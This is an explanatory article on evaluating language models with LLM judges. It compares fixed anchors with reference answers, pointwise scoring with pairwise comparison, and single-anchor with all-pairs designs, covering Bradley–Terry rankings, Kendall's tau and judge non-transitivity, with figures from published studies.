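# Judging model answers against a fixed reference, and how the choice of reference changes the result

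## What it means to judge answers against a fixed reference

Developers of large language models compare their systems by collecting answers to a common set of prompts and grading them. A program can grade answers to prompts that have one short correct answer. But much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as an essay, a travel plan or a piece of code, allows many good answers. Evaluators often use a second language model to grade these, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. In several widely used benchmarks, the judge compares every system's answer with the same reference answer, which is fixed in advance.

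Take a single prompt. Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at 20 dollars each, three copies of a history book at 30 dollars and two copies of a philosophy book at 45 dollars. How much does he spend? The correct total is 280 dollars. Three models answer:

- A: "5 × 20 = 100, 3 × 30 = 90 and 2 × 45 = 90, so 280 dollars."
- B: "He spent 280 dollars."
- C: "The total cost is 295 dollars."

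The evaluator also has a fourth answer, which another model wrote earlier: "The total cost is 280 dollars." The arithmetic problem and the wrong total of 295 come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice; the other answers are illustrations. The method is meant mainly for open-ended prompts, but an arithmetic example lets the reader check the judge's work.

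### Scores, pairs and a fixed opponent

A, B and C are the candidates. "Candidate" can mean either an answer or the model that wrote it. The judge is the language model or person that evaluates the candidates.

In pointwise scoring, the judge reads and scores one answer at a time. With Zheng and colleagues' default prompt, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 and might give A a 9, B an 8 and C a 2. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Three candidates make only three pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so many evaluators compare each candidate with only one fixed response per prompt. This response, or the model that wrote these responses, is called the anchor. In the example, the anchor is the fourth answer.

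A verdict is the judge's output on one comparison. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) write it as a whole number from −2 to 2, where 2 is a clear win for the candidate, 1 a slight win, 0 a tie, −1 a slight loss and −2 a clear loss. A careful judge might give 1 to A because it shows its working and the anchor does not, 0 to B because it says the same thing as the anchor in other words, and −2 to C because its total is wrong.

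A single prompt is weak evidence, so the evaluator repeats the comparison over several hundred prompts and averages the results. The usual average is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the candidate beats the anchor, with a tie counted as half a win. If a candidate wins on six prompts out of ten, ties on two and loses on two, its win rate is (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 10, or 70%. This average treats a slight win the same as a clear one. Some benchmarks average probabilities instead of counting wins. In AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for models that follow instructions, the judge gives a probability that the candidate's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the mean of these probabilities over all prompts. With either method, an anchor compared with itself should score 50%.

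### From win rates to a ranking

Suppose models A, B and C have win rates of 70%, 50% and 20% against the anchor over the full set of prompts. These results suggest that A is better than C, although no judge compared the two directly. This conclusion depends on transitivity, which means that if A is preferred to the anchor and the anchor to C, then A is preferred to C. A judge that rewards thoroughness in one pair and brevity in another can violate transitivity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that language-model judges do violate it on individual prompts, but assume that it holds well enough on average over a whole benchmark.

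The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns this reasoning into numbers. It gives each competitor i a strength s_i and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

Equal strengths give a chance of one half. Adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, so the evaluator is free to set one of them to zero. Let that be the anchor's. A's win rate of 70%, read as a chance of winning, then fixes its strength at ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.847, and C's 20% gives ln(0.2 / 0.8), about −1.386. The predicted chance that A beats C is

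e^0.847 / (e^0.847 + e^(−1.386)) ≈ 2.33 / (2.33 + 0.25) ≈ 0.90.

The 90% is a prediction about a match that never took place, and it depends on the assumption that one number per model captures everything the judge responds to. Placing the models on a single scale of strength assumes that preferences are transitive, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

When an evaluator compares many pairs of models, the strengths can no longer reproduce every win rate exactly, so the evaluator picks the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranks models this way, using votes from website visitors who each compare answers from two anonymous models.

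To find out whether an anchor has produced a good ranking, an evaluator needs a second ranking to hold it against and a measure of agreement between the two. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. Let two more models, D and E, join the example. An all-pairs ranking, which comes from comparing every model with every other, puts the five in the order A, B, C, D, E. The ranking obtained through the anchor is B, A, C, E, D. Five models make ten pairs. Eight of the pairs stand in the same order in both rankings, and two, A with B and D with E, are reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

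tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define the quality of an anchor as the tau between the ranking it yields and a trusted ranking, which comes from either all-pairs comparisons or human votes. Their 22 models make 231 pairs, so a fall of 0.1 in tau means about a dozen more pairs are in the wrong order. Tau doesn't measure how far apart two models are in quality, so some of those pairs may be so evenly matched that their order hardly matters.

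### Opponent or guide

So far, the judge has compared candidates with the fixed response to decide which is better. An evaluator can also give the judge the fixed response as a reference answer, a guide to what a good or correct answer contains. The judge then checks the candidates against it without judging the reference answer itself. When the judge is marking for correctness, a candidate can at best agree with the reference answer, whereas it can beat an anchor.

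A judge can use a reference answer both when scoring a single answer and when comparing a pair. One of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues print contains a question, a reference answer and two assistants' answers. It instructs the judge to begin by comparing both assistants' answers with the reference answer, which is not itself competing.

Using a fixed response as an anchor rather than as a reference answer can change the outcome completely. The table shows the verdicts on the three candidates when the correct "280 dollars" and the incorrect "295 dollars" are each used in both roles.

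| Candidate | "280" as anchor | "280" as reference answer | "295" as anchor | "295" as reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (280, with working) | slight win | correct | clear win | wrong |
| B (280) | tie | correct | clear win | wrong |
| C (295) | clear loss | wrong | tie | correct |

When the response is correct, using it as an anchor or as a reference answer gives roughly the same result. The differences are that B earns half a point for tying with the anchor but full marks for matching the reference answer, and that A earns credit for its working only against the anchor. When the response is incorrect, the two roles produce opposite rankings. A and B both beat "295 dollars" when it is the anchor, but when it is the reference answer, A and B are marked wrong and C is marked right. A weak response is therefore still usable as an anchor, at least in principle, while an error in a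 reference answer carries over into the verdicts of any judge that relies on it.

The table assumes a judge that adds correctly when it compares answers and accepts the reference answer when it has one. Real judges do not always behave this way. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to the bookstore question, 115 dollars and 295 dollars, with no reference answer. GPT-4 correctly listed the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and judged that answer correct. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the question, it answered 280. The competing answer had in effect served as a guide, so an evaluator who presents a response as a competitor cannot be sure that the judge will treat it only as one.

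That pull is close to what psychologists call anchoring, the drift of a person's estimate towards a number seen earlier. In model evaluation, however, "anchor" means a fixed opponent, whether or not its content sways the judge. Many papers use "baseline" for the anchor, and some use "reference".

### How fixed opponents came into use

The reference answer is the older of the two devices. BLEU (2002, for machine translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) score a text, without a judge, by how many words it shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes such measures as easy to compute but poor on open-ended tasks, and the bookstore sum shows one reason. C's "The total cost is 295 dollars" shares five of its six words with the reference text "The total cost is 280 dollars", while A's worked solution shares little more than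 the last two words. Counting shared words therefore favours C's wrong answer. Dubois and colleagues point out that open-ended prompts also make it hard to collect enough reference texts to cover the range of valid answers.

Judging answers against a fixed opponent became practical once models such as GPT-4 could read two answers and say which was better. An early case is the evaluation in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a March blog post that introduced the chatbot of that name. The developers collected answers to 80 questions from five chatbots and had GPT-4 rate them out of ten, two chatbots at a time. Vicuna, the system under test, appeared in all four pairings. Its ratings totalled 704 when paired with Alpaca, a weaker model, and 638 when paired with ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had scored each answer on its merits alone, the totals should have been about equal. Some of the gap may be noise in the scoring,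 but it looks as though an answer's rating depended on the answer shown next to it. The developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

Two months later, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on training models with human feedback, and made the win rate against one fixed model their standard measure. They used 805 instructions and chose OpenAI's Davinci003 as the opponent because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. They called it the "reference model", but in the terms defined above it is an anchor, since the judge compares answers with it and does not consult it. AlpacaEval grew out of this work and by 2024 had moved to a much stronger anchor, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues accurately class AlpacaEval as "reference-free", because the judge sees an opponent's answer but no reference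 answer.

Chiang and colleagues used both a reference answer and a fixed opponent in a benchmark they built in 2024 from 350 user prompts on Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, received a reference answer and two competing answers, one from the candidate model and one from the anchor, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301. GPT-4-Turbo had also written the reference answer, after reading answers from three models including itself. Because judges tend to favour an answer for its position, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders, making 700 comparisons per candidate. They counted a significant win or loss three times so that the score would reflect the margin, which a plain win rate ignores.

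Arena-Hard-Auto, usually shortened to Arena-Hard, followed in June 2024. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 gathered by Chatbot Arena and compared every model with GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own solution to each prompt, rather than receiving a reference answer, then compares the model's answer with GPT-4-0314's and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model and costs about 20 US dollars. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the verdicts into scores. A second version has 750 prompts, including 250 for creative writing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used that version to try each of 22 models as the anchor and compared the resulting rankings.

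## Choosing between scoring answers singly and comparing them

An evaluator who uses an anchor has already chosen to compare answers rather than score them one at a time. Pointwise scoring is simpler, since each answer needs only one reading and there is no anchor to choose. Comparison is worth the extra work only if it gives better verdicts, which depends on the answers, the judge and how the evaluator interprets the judge's output.

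### What the judge has to do in each format

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote matching prompts for the two formats. Both give the judge a question with formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs, and tell it to check every rule and ignore length. With the pointwise prompt, the judge sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 7. With the pairwise prompt, it sees two answers and chooses A, B or, for a tie, C.

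A judge needs a scale to score an answer, and that scale may not be consistent. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), human raters' scales differ from person to person even after careful training, and one person's scale can change from day to day. Language models' scales also differ. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, asked several models to mark answers to short factual questions without showing them the correct answers. Google's gemma-3-27b-it marked 91% of the attempted answers as correct, although the best model under test was right about 54% of the time.

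Scoring answers singly also produces ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score answers from 1 to 9 on a dataset that labels one answer in every pair as better. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 35%.

Comparing two answers requires no scoring scale, but it puts weight on whatever differs between them. If both are correct, the difference may be length or tone. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) likens this to hiring an engineer, where an interviewer choosing between two applicants may pick the more fluent speaker over the one with stronger technical skills.

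### Planted distractions

Tripathi and colleagues measured this effect on answers from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of 80 questions. They recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts or errors. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and about 9% under pointwise scoring. Results were similar across the three kinds of rewriting and the four judges, which were Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake, since the judge may have been wrong the first time, and most MT-Bench questions have no answer key to check against.

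A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. When two answers both followed every rule and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. The pointwise judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score would also produce many ties, so this result alone doesn't show that pointwise scoring is better. But Tripathi and colleagues also paired answers that followed the rules with answers that broke one, two or three of them. Judges using either format usually picked the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two rules, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

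They then rewrote all the answers of the three lowest-ranked of the six models in an assertive style. These models climbed steeply in the pairwise ranking but moved much less in the pointwise ranking. However, the pointwise ranking placed GPT-4, the most capable of the six, among the low-ranked models, so its resistance to manipulation did not make it accurate.

Jeong and colleagues found that the choice between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison depends on the kind of answers being judged. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer 78% of the time when scoring and 68% when comparing. Accuracy dropped from 52% to 36%, well below chance, for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only from 88% to 86% for GPT-4o, the stronger judge. Comparison worked better on ordinary answers from MT-Bench,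 where GPT-4o agreed with human verdicts 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring.

Jeong and colleagues asked judges for an explanation before each pairwise verdict and read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw that should have decided the verdict but still preferred the flawed answer.

Recent judges may be harder to sway, at least by length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. But they tested only pairwise comparison, and a correlation across naturally occurring answers does not isolate the effect of length as deliberately changing an answer's length would. They also did not test the effects of confidence or flattery.

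### When scores and verdicts contradict each other

A judge's scores can disagree with its pairwise verdicts, which suggests that the two formats don't measure the same quality. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured how often the two conflict using 10,800 pairs of answers to prompts from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when the two orders disagreed. Scores and verdicts conflicted in 37% of pairs for Llama-3.2-3B, 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o.

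Some of these conflicts involve tied scores rather than reversals. Wang, Song and colleagues count a contradiction when both answers score 4 but the judge prefers one in the direct comparison, and a five-point scale makes equal scores common. They therefore asked for scores on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Conflicts fell from 23% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. Coarse scores thus explain part of the disagreement, but much of it remains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, contradicted itself in 59% of pairs on the original scale, twice as often as Llama-3.1-8B.

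If a judge's single scores contradict its comparisons, at least one of the two results is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because a judge that overrates long answers in both formats would still give consistent results.

### Checking both formats against known answers

Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) compared the rankings that both formats produce with rankings by accuracy. They used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult academic questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (mixed reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. They ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy, depending on the benchmark, and then ranked the same models in two ways without the answer key. In the pairwise version, a judge chose which of two models'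 answers was more likely to be correct, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the verdicts into a ranking. In the direct version, the judge marked each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the ranking by accuracy.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Pairwise, mean of five benchmarks | Direct, mean of five | Pairwise, SimpleQA | Direct, SimpleQA |
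|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Remeli and Hardt's conference slides summarise the agreement as a tau above 0.79. That is the average for gpt-oss-20b, whose tau ranges from 0.56 on SimpleQA to 0.88 on MMLU-Pro. The result is still impressive for a judge that could answer only one in twenty SimpleQA questions.

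For the three OpenAI judges at the top of the table, the two formats perform about equally well on average. Comparison helps most when the judge doesn't know the answers, though even then it doesn't always help. Phi-4 marked most non-answers as incorrect, which counted against models that decline to answer when unsure. Gemma-3-27b-it did better with direct marking. It rejected too few answers for its marks to be useful as measures of accuracy, but the rejected answers came mostly from the weakest models, so the marks still put the models in roughly the right order.

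The good rankings are hard to explain by correctness alone, because in almost 58% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong. Using only these pairs, Remeli and Hardt still obtained an average tau of 0.68 with gpt-oss-20b, against 0.80 with all pairs. Part of the explanation is a fault they call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Weaker models did this more often, so a judge that chose answers without echo tended to favour the more accurate model.

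To check that echo itself influenced the judge, they inserted it into 500 pairs of BBH answers. The judge, o3, preferred the first answer in 65% of the unaltered pairs, in 29% when that answer contained echo and in 81% when the other one did. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, this 52-point swing shrank to 7 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 108 pairs per condition. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive tone could outweigh a broken formatting rule. The two findings are compatible because a wrong final answer is a more serious fault than a missing keyword, and o3 is a stronger judge than any that Tripathi and colleagues used.

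Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, give another reason why unreliable verdicts can yield reliable rankings. Using a simulation and two collections of texts with human ratings, they found that inconsistent verdicts occur mainly between competitors of similar quality, where a mistake has little effect on the ranking. This argument applies to errors that could favor either competitor, but not to a style that one developer builds into every answer, which would push every verdict in the same direction. Remeli and Hardt did not test models tuned to win comparisons. They also compared many pairs of models, rather than every model with one anchor, and used only questions with known answers.

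### Reading the judge's probabilities

The direct judge in that study chose from only three labels, which is about the coarsest form of pointwise scoring. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can get a finer score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one.

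Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and answer B a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The two answers tie on their most likely score, which is 8, but A wins on average score, 8.4 to 7.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when the most likely scores tied, the answer with the higher average was the better one about 70% of the time.

The table shows how this changes the comparison on the same dataset, RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024), which has 2,985 labelled pairs. The figures are percentages of correct choices, with half credit for a tie. Unless stated otherwise, the judge gave no explanation before its verdict.

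| Judge and format | Most likely output | Average over probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise | 58.9 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise, after an explanation | 68.9 | 74.2 |

Averaging cuts the advantage of pairwise comparison from 5.7 points to 2.5 for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring does better than pairwise comparison with or without averaging. Asking Llama for an explanation first improved its comparisons but lowered its pointwise result from 79.3% to 72.7%. Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute this drop to the judge putting nearly all the probability on one score after it has written an explanation.

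This casts some doubt on the reversal that Jeong and colleagues found. For pointwise scoring, they averaged over probabilities on the adversarial pairs but used the written scores on MT-Bench, where ties were also possible. Part of pairwise comparison's 17-point lead on MT-Bench may therefore come from tied scores. When Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged in both formats, pairwise comparison with GPT-4o led by only 2.7 points on the MT-Bench pairs on which all human raters agreed.

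Probabilities can also mislead. If a judge's pairwise probabilities were consistent with one another, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank texts in the same order whether it used the probabilities or only the winners. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that the two orders differ. When DeepSeek-LLM-7b-Chat judged machine-written summaries, using only the winners matched human ratings better, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.33 using the probabilities. Some commercial models don't expose their probabilities, so evaluators have to use finer scales or repeated scoring instead.

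### Conditions that favour each format

Comparing answers works well when the judge is strong and the answers are ordinary and differ only slightly, as is usual when developers rank chatbots on open-ended prompts. It also suits questions the judge cannot answer, if the evaluator wants only a ranking. The evidence conflicts for small judges. Wang, Zhang and Choi recommend scoring answers singly, but phi-4 ranked models far better by comparing them. The likely reason is that Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged scores on a nine-point scale, while phi-4 chose among three labels. Their advice therefore probably holds only where the evaluator can read the probabilities the judge gives each score.

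Pointwise scoring is the safer choice when the judge has a definite requirement to check, or when developers may tune their models' style to please the judge. An evaluator also needs it to tell whether the best model is any good, because a ranking looks the same when every model fails. Rare but severe failures also lower an average score more than they lower a win rate. Suppose one model scores 9 on eight prompts and 1 on two, and another scores 8 on all ten. The first wins eight comparisons out of ten but has the lower average, 7.4 against 8. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) describes the same pattern with automatic metrics instead of language-model judges. The average is probably the better guide for a medical chatbot, while the win rate may be better for a writing assistant.

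Jeong and colleagues also tried a combination, PREPAIR, in which the judge analyses each answer separately and then compares the two using both analyses. PREPAIR raised GPT-4o-mini's pairwise accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, matching its pointwise accuracy, but lowered its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 67% to 64%. Analysing the answers separately requires extra calls to the judge, but an evaluator using an anchor can analyse the anchor's answer once per prompt and reuse that analysis for every candidate.

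## Deciding between one anchor and comparing every pair

The main expense in comparing answers is the number of comparisons. Using a single anchor keeps that number low. Comparing every pair requires many times more, but each model is then compared with many others, so the ranking no longer depends on how the judge reacts to one of them.

### The cost in judgements

With M models and N prompts, using one of the models as the anchor takes N(M − 1) judgements, and comparing all pairs takes N × M(M − 1)/2. For the 22 models and 750 prompts of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, all pairs come to 231 × 750 = 173,250 judgements. One anchor needs 21 × 750 = 15,750. (They count 16,500, allowing 750 for each of the 22 models.)

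Comparing all pairs therefore costs M/2 times as much, or 11 times as much here. At two cents per verdict, the price for the first version of Arena-Hard, that is roughly 3,500 dollars instead of 315. Many organisations could pay that, but a leaderboard of 200 models would cost about 300,000 dollars instead of 3,000. Adding a 23rd model takes 750 judgements with an anchor and 16,500 with all pairs. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these judgement counts and dollar amounts. The cost of producing the answers is the same either way, because each model answers each prompt once.

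### The precision that the extra judgements buy

Suppose that the models are nearly equal, so each has about an even chance of winning any comparison, and that the verdicts are independent wins or losses. If two models are compared n times and one wins a share p of the comparisons, the estimated difference in their Bradley–Terry strengths is ln(p / (1 − p)). Its variance is about 1 / (n × p(1 − p)), which is 4/n when p is one half.

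With an anchor, the evaluator divides a budget of B judgements among M − 1 candidates, so each candidate meets the anchor B/(M − 1) times. Each candidate's strength relative to the anchor then has a variance of 4(M − 1)/B. To compare two candidates, the evaluator subtracts one estimate from the other, and the two variances add up:

variance with one anchor = 8(M − 1)/B

With all pairs, the evaluator divides the same budget among M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so n = 2B / (M(M − 1)). The evidence on any two models now includes their direct comparison, with variance 4/n, and M − 2 indirect routes, one through each of the other models, with variance 8/n each. The best estimate weights every route by its precision, which is one divided by the variance, and the precisions add up:

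n/4 + (M − 2) × n/8 = nM/8

variance with all pairs = 8/(nM) = 4(M − 1)/B

For the same number of judgements, comparing every pair gives half the variance of using one anchor. The evaluator learns about both candidates when they are compared with each other, but about only one when a candidate is compared with the anchor.

With 22 models and 15,750 judgements, the standard error of the difference in strength between two models is 0.103 when every model is compared with one anchor and 0.073 when the judgements are spread over all pairs. For two models of nearly equal strength, these correspond to errors of about 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points in the predicted win rate. Comparing all pairs with the full 173,250 judgements reduces the error to about half a percentage point.

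The real saving is smaller because judgements are not independent. If A writes an unusually good answer to one prompt, judging that answer against 21 opponents does not show how A would do on other prompts. Using an anchor also has a small advantage that the formula leaves out. When the anchor's answer to a prompt is poor, every candidate gains, and much of this shared error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one candidate's result from another's.

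Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested both designs on samples of 50 to 750 prompts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and measured how well the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's human votes. As they added prompts, the all-pairs ranking's agreement varied less from sample to sample, but its average hardly changed. The average for single anchors started lower and nearly reached the all-pairs average at around 600 prompts. Comparing all pairs on 68 prompts cost about as much as using one anchor on 750, and the two designs then agreed with people about equally well on average. The 68 prompts would be the riskier choice, since a small sample can easily be unrepresentative.

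### Two anchors, two rankings

More judgements reduce random error, but they don't remove bias caused by the choice of anchor. Suppose model A writes long answers, model B writes shorter, more accurate ones, and the judge favours length. Length helps A against an anchor that writes short answers, but not against one whose answers are as long as A's, so accuracy counts for more in the second comparison.

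| Candidate | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 45% |
| B | 58% | 52% |

A ranks above B when X is the anchor but below B when Y is. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that A would beat B 56% of the time based on the first column and 43% based on the second, so no single set of strengths fits both columns.

The table nevertheless contains no cycle. B beats Y, Y beats A and A beats X, so the order is transitive, with B above A. Transitivity settles the order of two candidates only when the anchor lies between them, as Y does here. When both candidates beat the anchor, the evaluator must also assume that the one with the higher win rate is the better model. The Bradley–Terry model includes this assumption, but a judge can violate it without producing a cycle.

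### How often judges break transitivity

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured both kinds of failure. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that one was better, and the researchers averaged the probabilities from four calls, two with the answers in each order.

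Their hard measure uses three models' answers to one prompt. A probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, and anything outside that range counts as a win or a loss. A prompt counts as a violation if the three verdicts contradict one another, either in a cycle or through ties, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

Their soft measure tests how well the Bradley–Terry formula predicts each pair's probability from the other two pairs. It expresses the gap as a Jensen–Shannon divergence and averages this over the three pairs. The divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they match. Win rates over the whole benchmark show such a gap. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

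The table gives the percentage of prompts with a hard violation for four trios of models, with and without the tie band.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, large gap | 4.0 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Large gap, small gap | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Small gap, large gap | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
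| Small gap, small gap | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo broke transitivity on about 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, regardless of how much the models differed in quality. Most of these violations depend on the tie band, and without it neither judge exceeds 3%. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was still less consistent on the soft measure, which does not use the band. Its deviation was 0.26 to 0.27, about twice GPT-4-Turbo's 0.11 to 0.14.

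Much of the non-transitivity comes from position bias. On 217 of the 805 prompts for the closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo kept all three preferences when the answers swapped positions. Its preferences were non-transitive on only one of those prompts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's own reasoning is also partly non-transitive, but for this trio and judge prompt, that conclusion depends on a single case.

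Asking for an explanation before the verdict made the judge less sensitive to order but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. One possible reason is that judges that explain first are nearly certain of their verdicts, as Wang, Zhang and Choi described. If such a judge gives opposite verdicts in the two orders, the average is close to 0.5 and counts as a tie. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria instead reduced the violations only slightly, to 64.

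The researchers found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all the prompts, but one appeared when they used only one call per comparison, in a random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The rankings differed between anchors even though there were no cycles. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models (20%) held the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models held the same rank in any two rankings.

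Some of this movement would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge. In AlpacaEval's results, four of the models had win rates between 21.4% and 22.6%, and the standard error of a win rate in that range over 805 prompts is up to about 1.5 points. Chance alone could reorder those four whenever the anchor changed, so the 20% figure overstates the effect of non-transitivity.

### Newer judges

GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo both date from 2023. For more recent judges, the results depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Brocai and Becker tested six small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3, on two collections of 200 texts each. Every judge had a strict cycle rate of 0.0% on both collections. Contradictions in which texts A and C each tied with B but not with each other ranged from 4% of trios for the larger Ministral to 29% for Gemma-3-4B.

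*TrustJudge* counts the last pattern as an inconsistency. Brocai and Becker argue convincingly that it can be reasonable. A judge may be unable to tell A from B or B from C but still see a difference between A and C, because the two small gaps add up. Gemma-3-4B's many violations also did little damage. Its ranking of the school texts correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which had about 11% violations.

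Other experiments did find strict cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The newer models did worse, so making models more capable in general has not reliably removed the problem. According to the literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), intransitivity is common and usually worse for weaker judges, but varies with the task.

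A low average rate of cycles can hide a few very unreliable prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small-3.1, produced cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of trios, but between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. On the worst document, 30.4% of Mistral-Small's trios were cycles, more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Removing the cycles with a repair algorithm barely changed the overall ranking.

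None of these experiments repeats the ranking of a set of models under every possible anchor. The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues comes closest to a replication, and its five judges include GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models from 2025.

### Unstable ranks in a stable order

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the 22 single-anchor rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking. This seems hard to square with only four models in 20 keeping their rank, but the two figures measure different things. Take a list of 22 models and swap the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on to the end. No model keeps its rank, yet only 11 of the 231 pairs have changed order:

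tau = (220 − 11) / 231 ≈ 0.905

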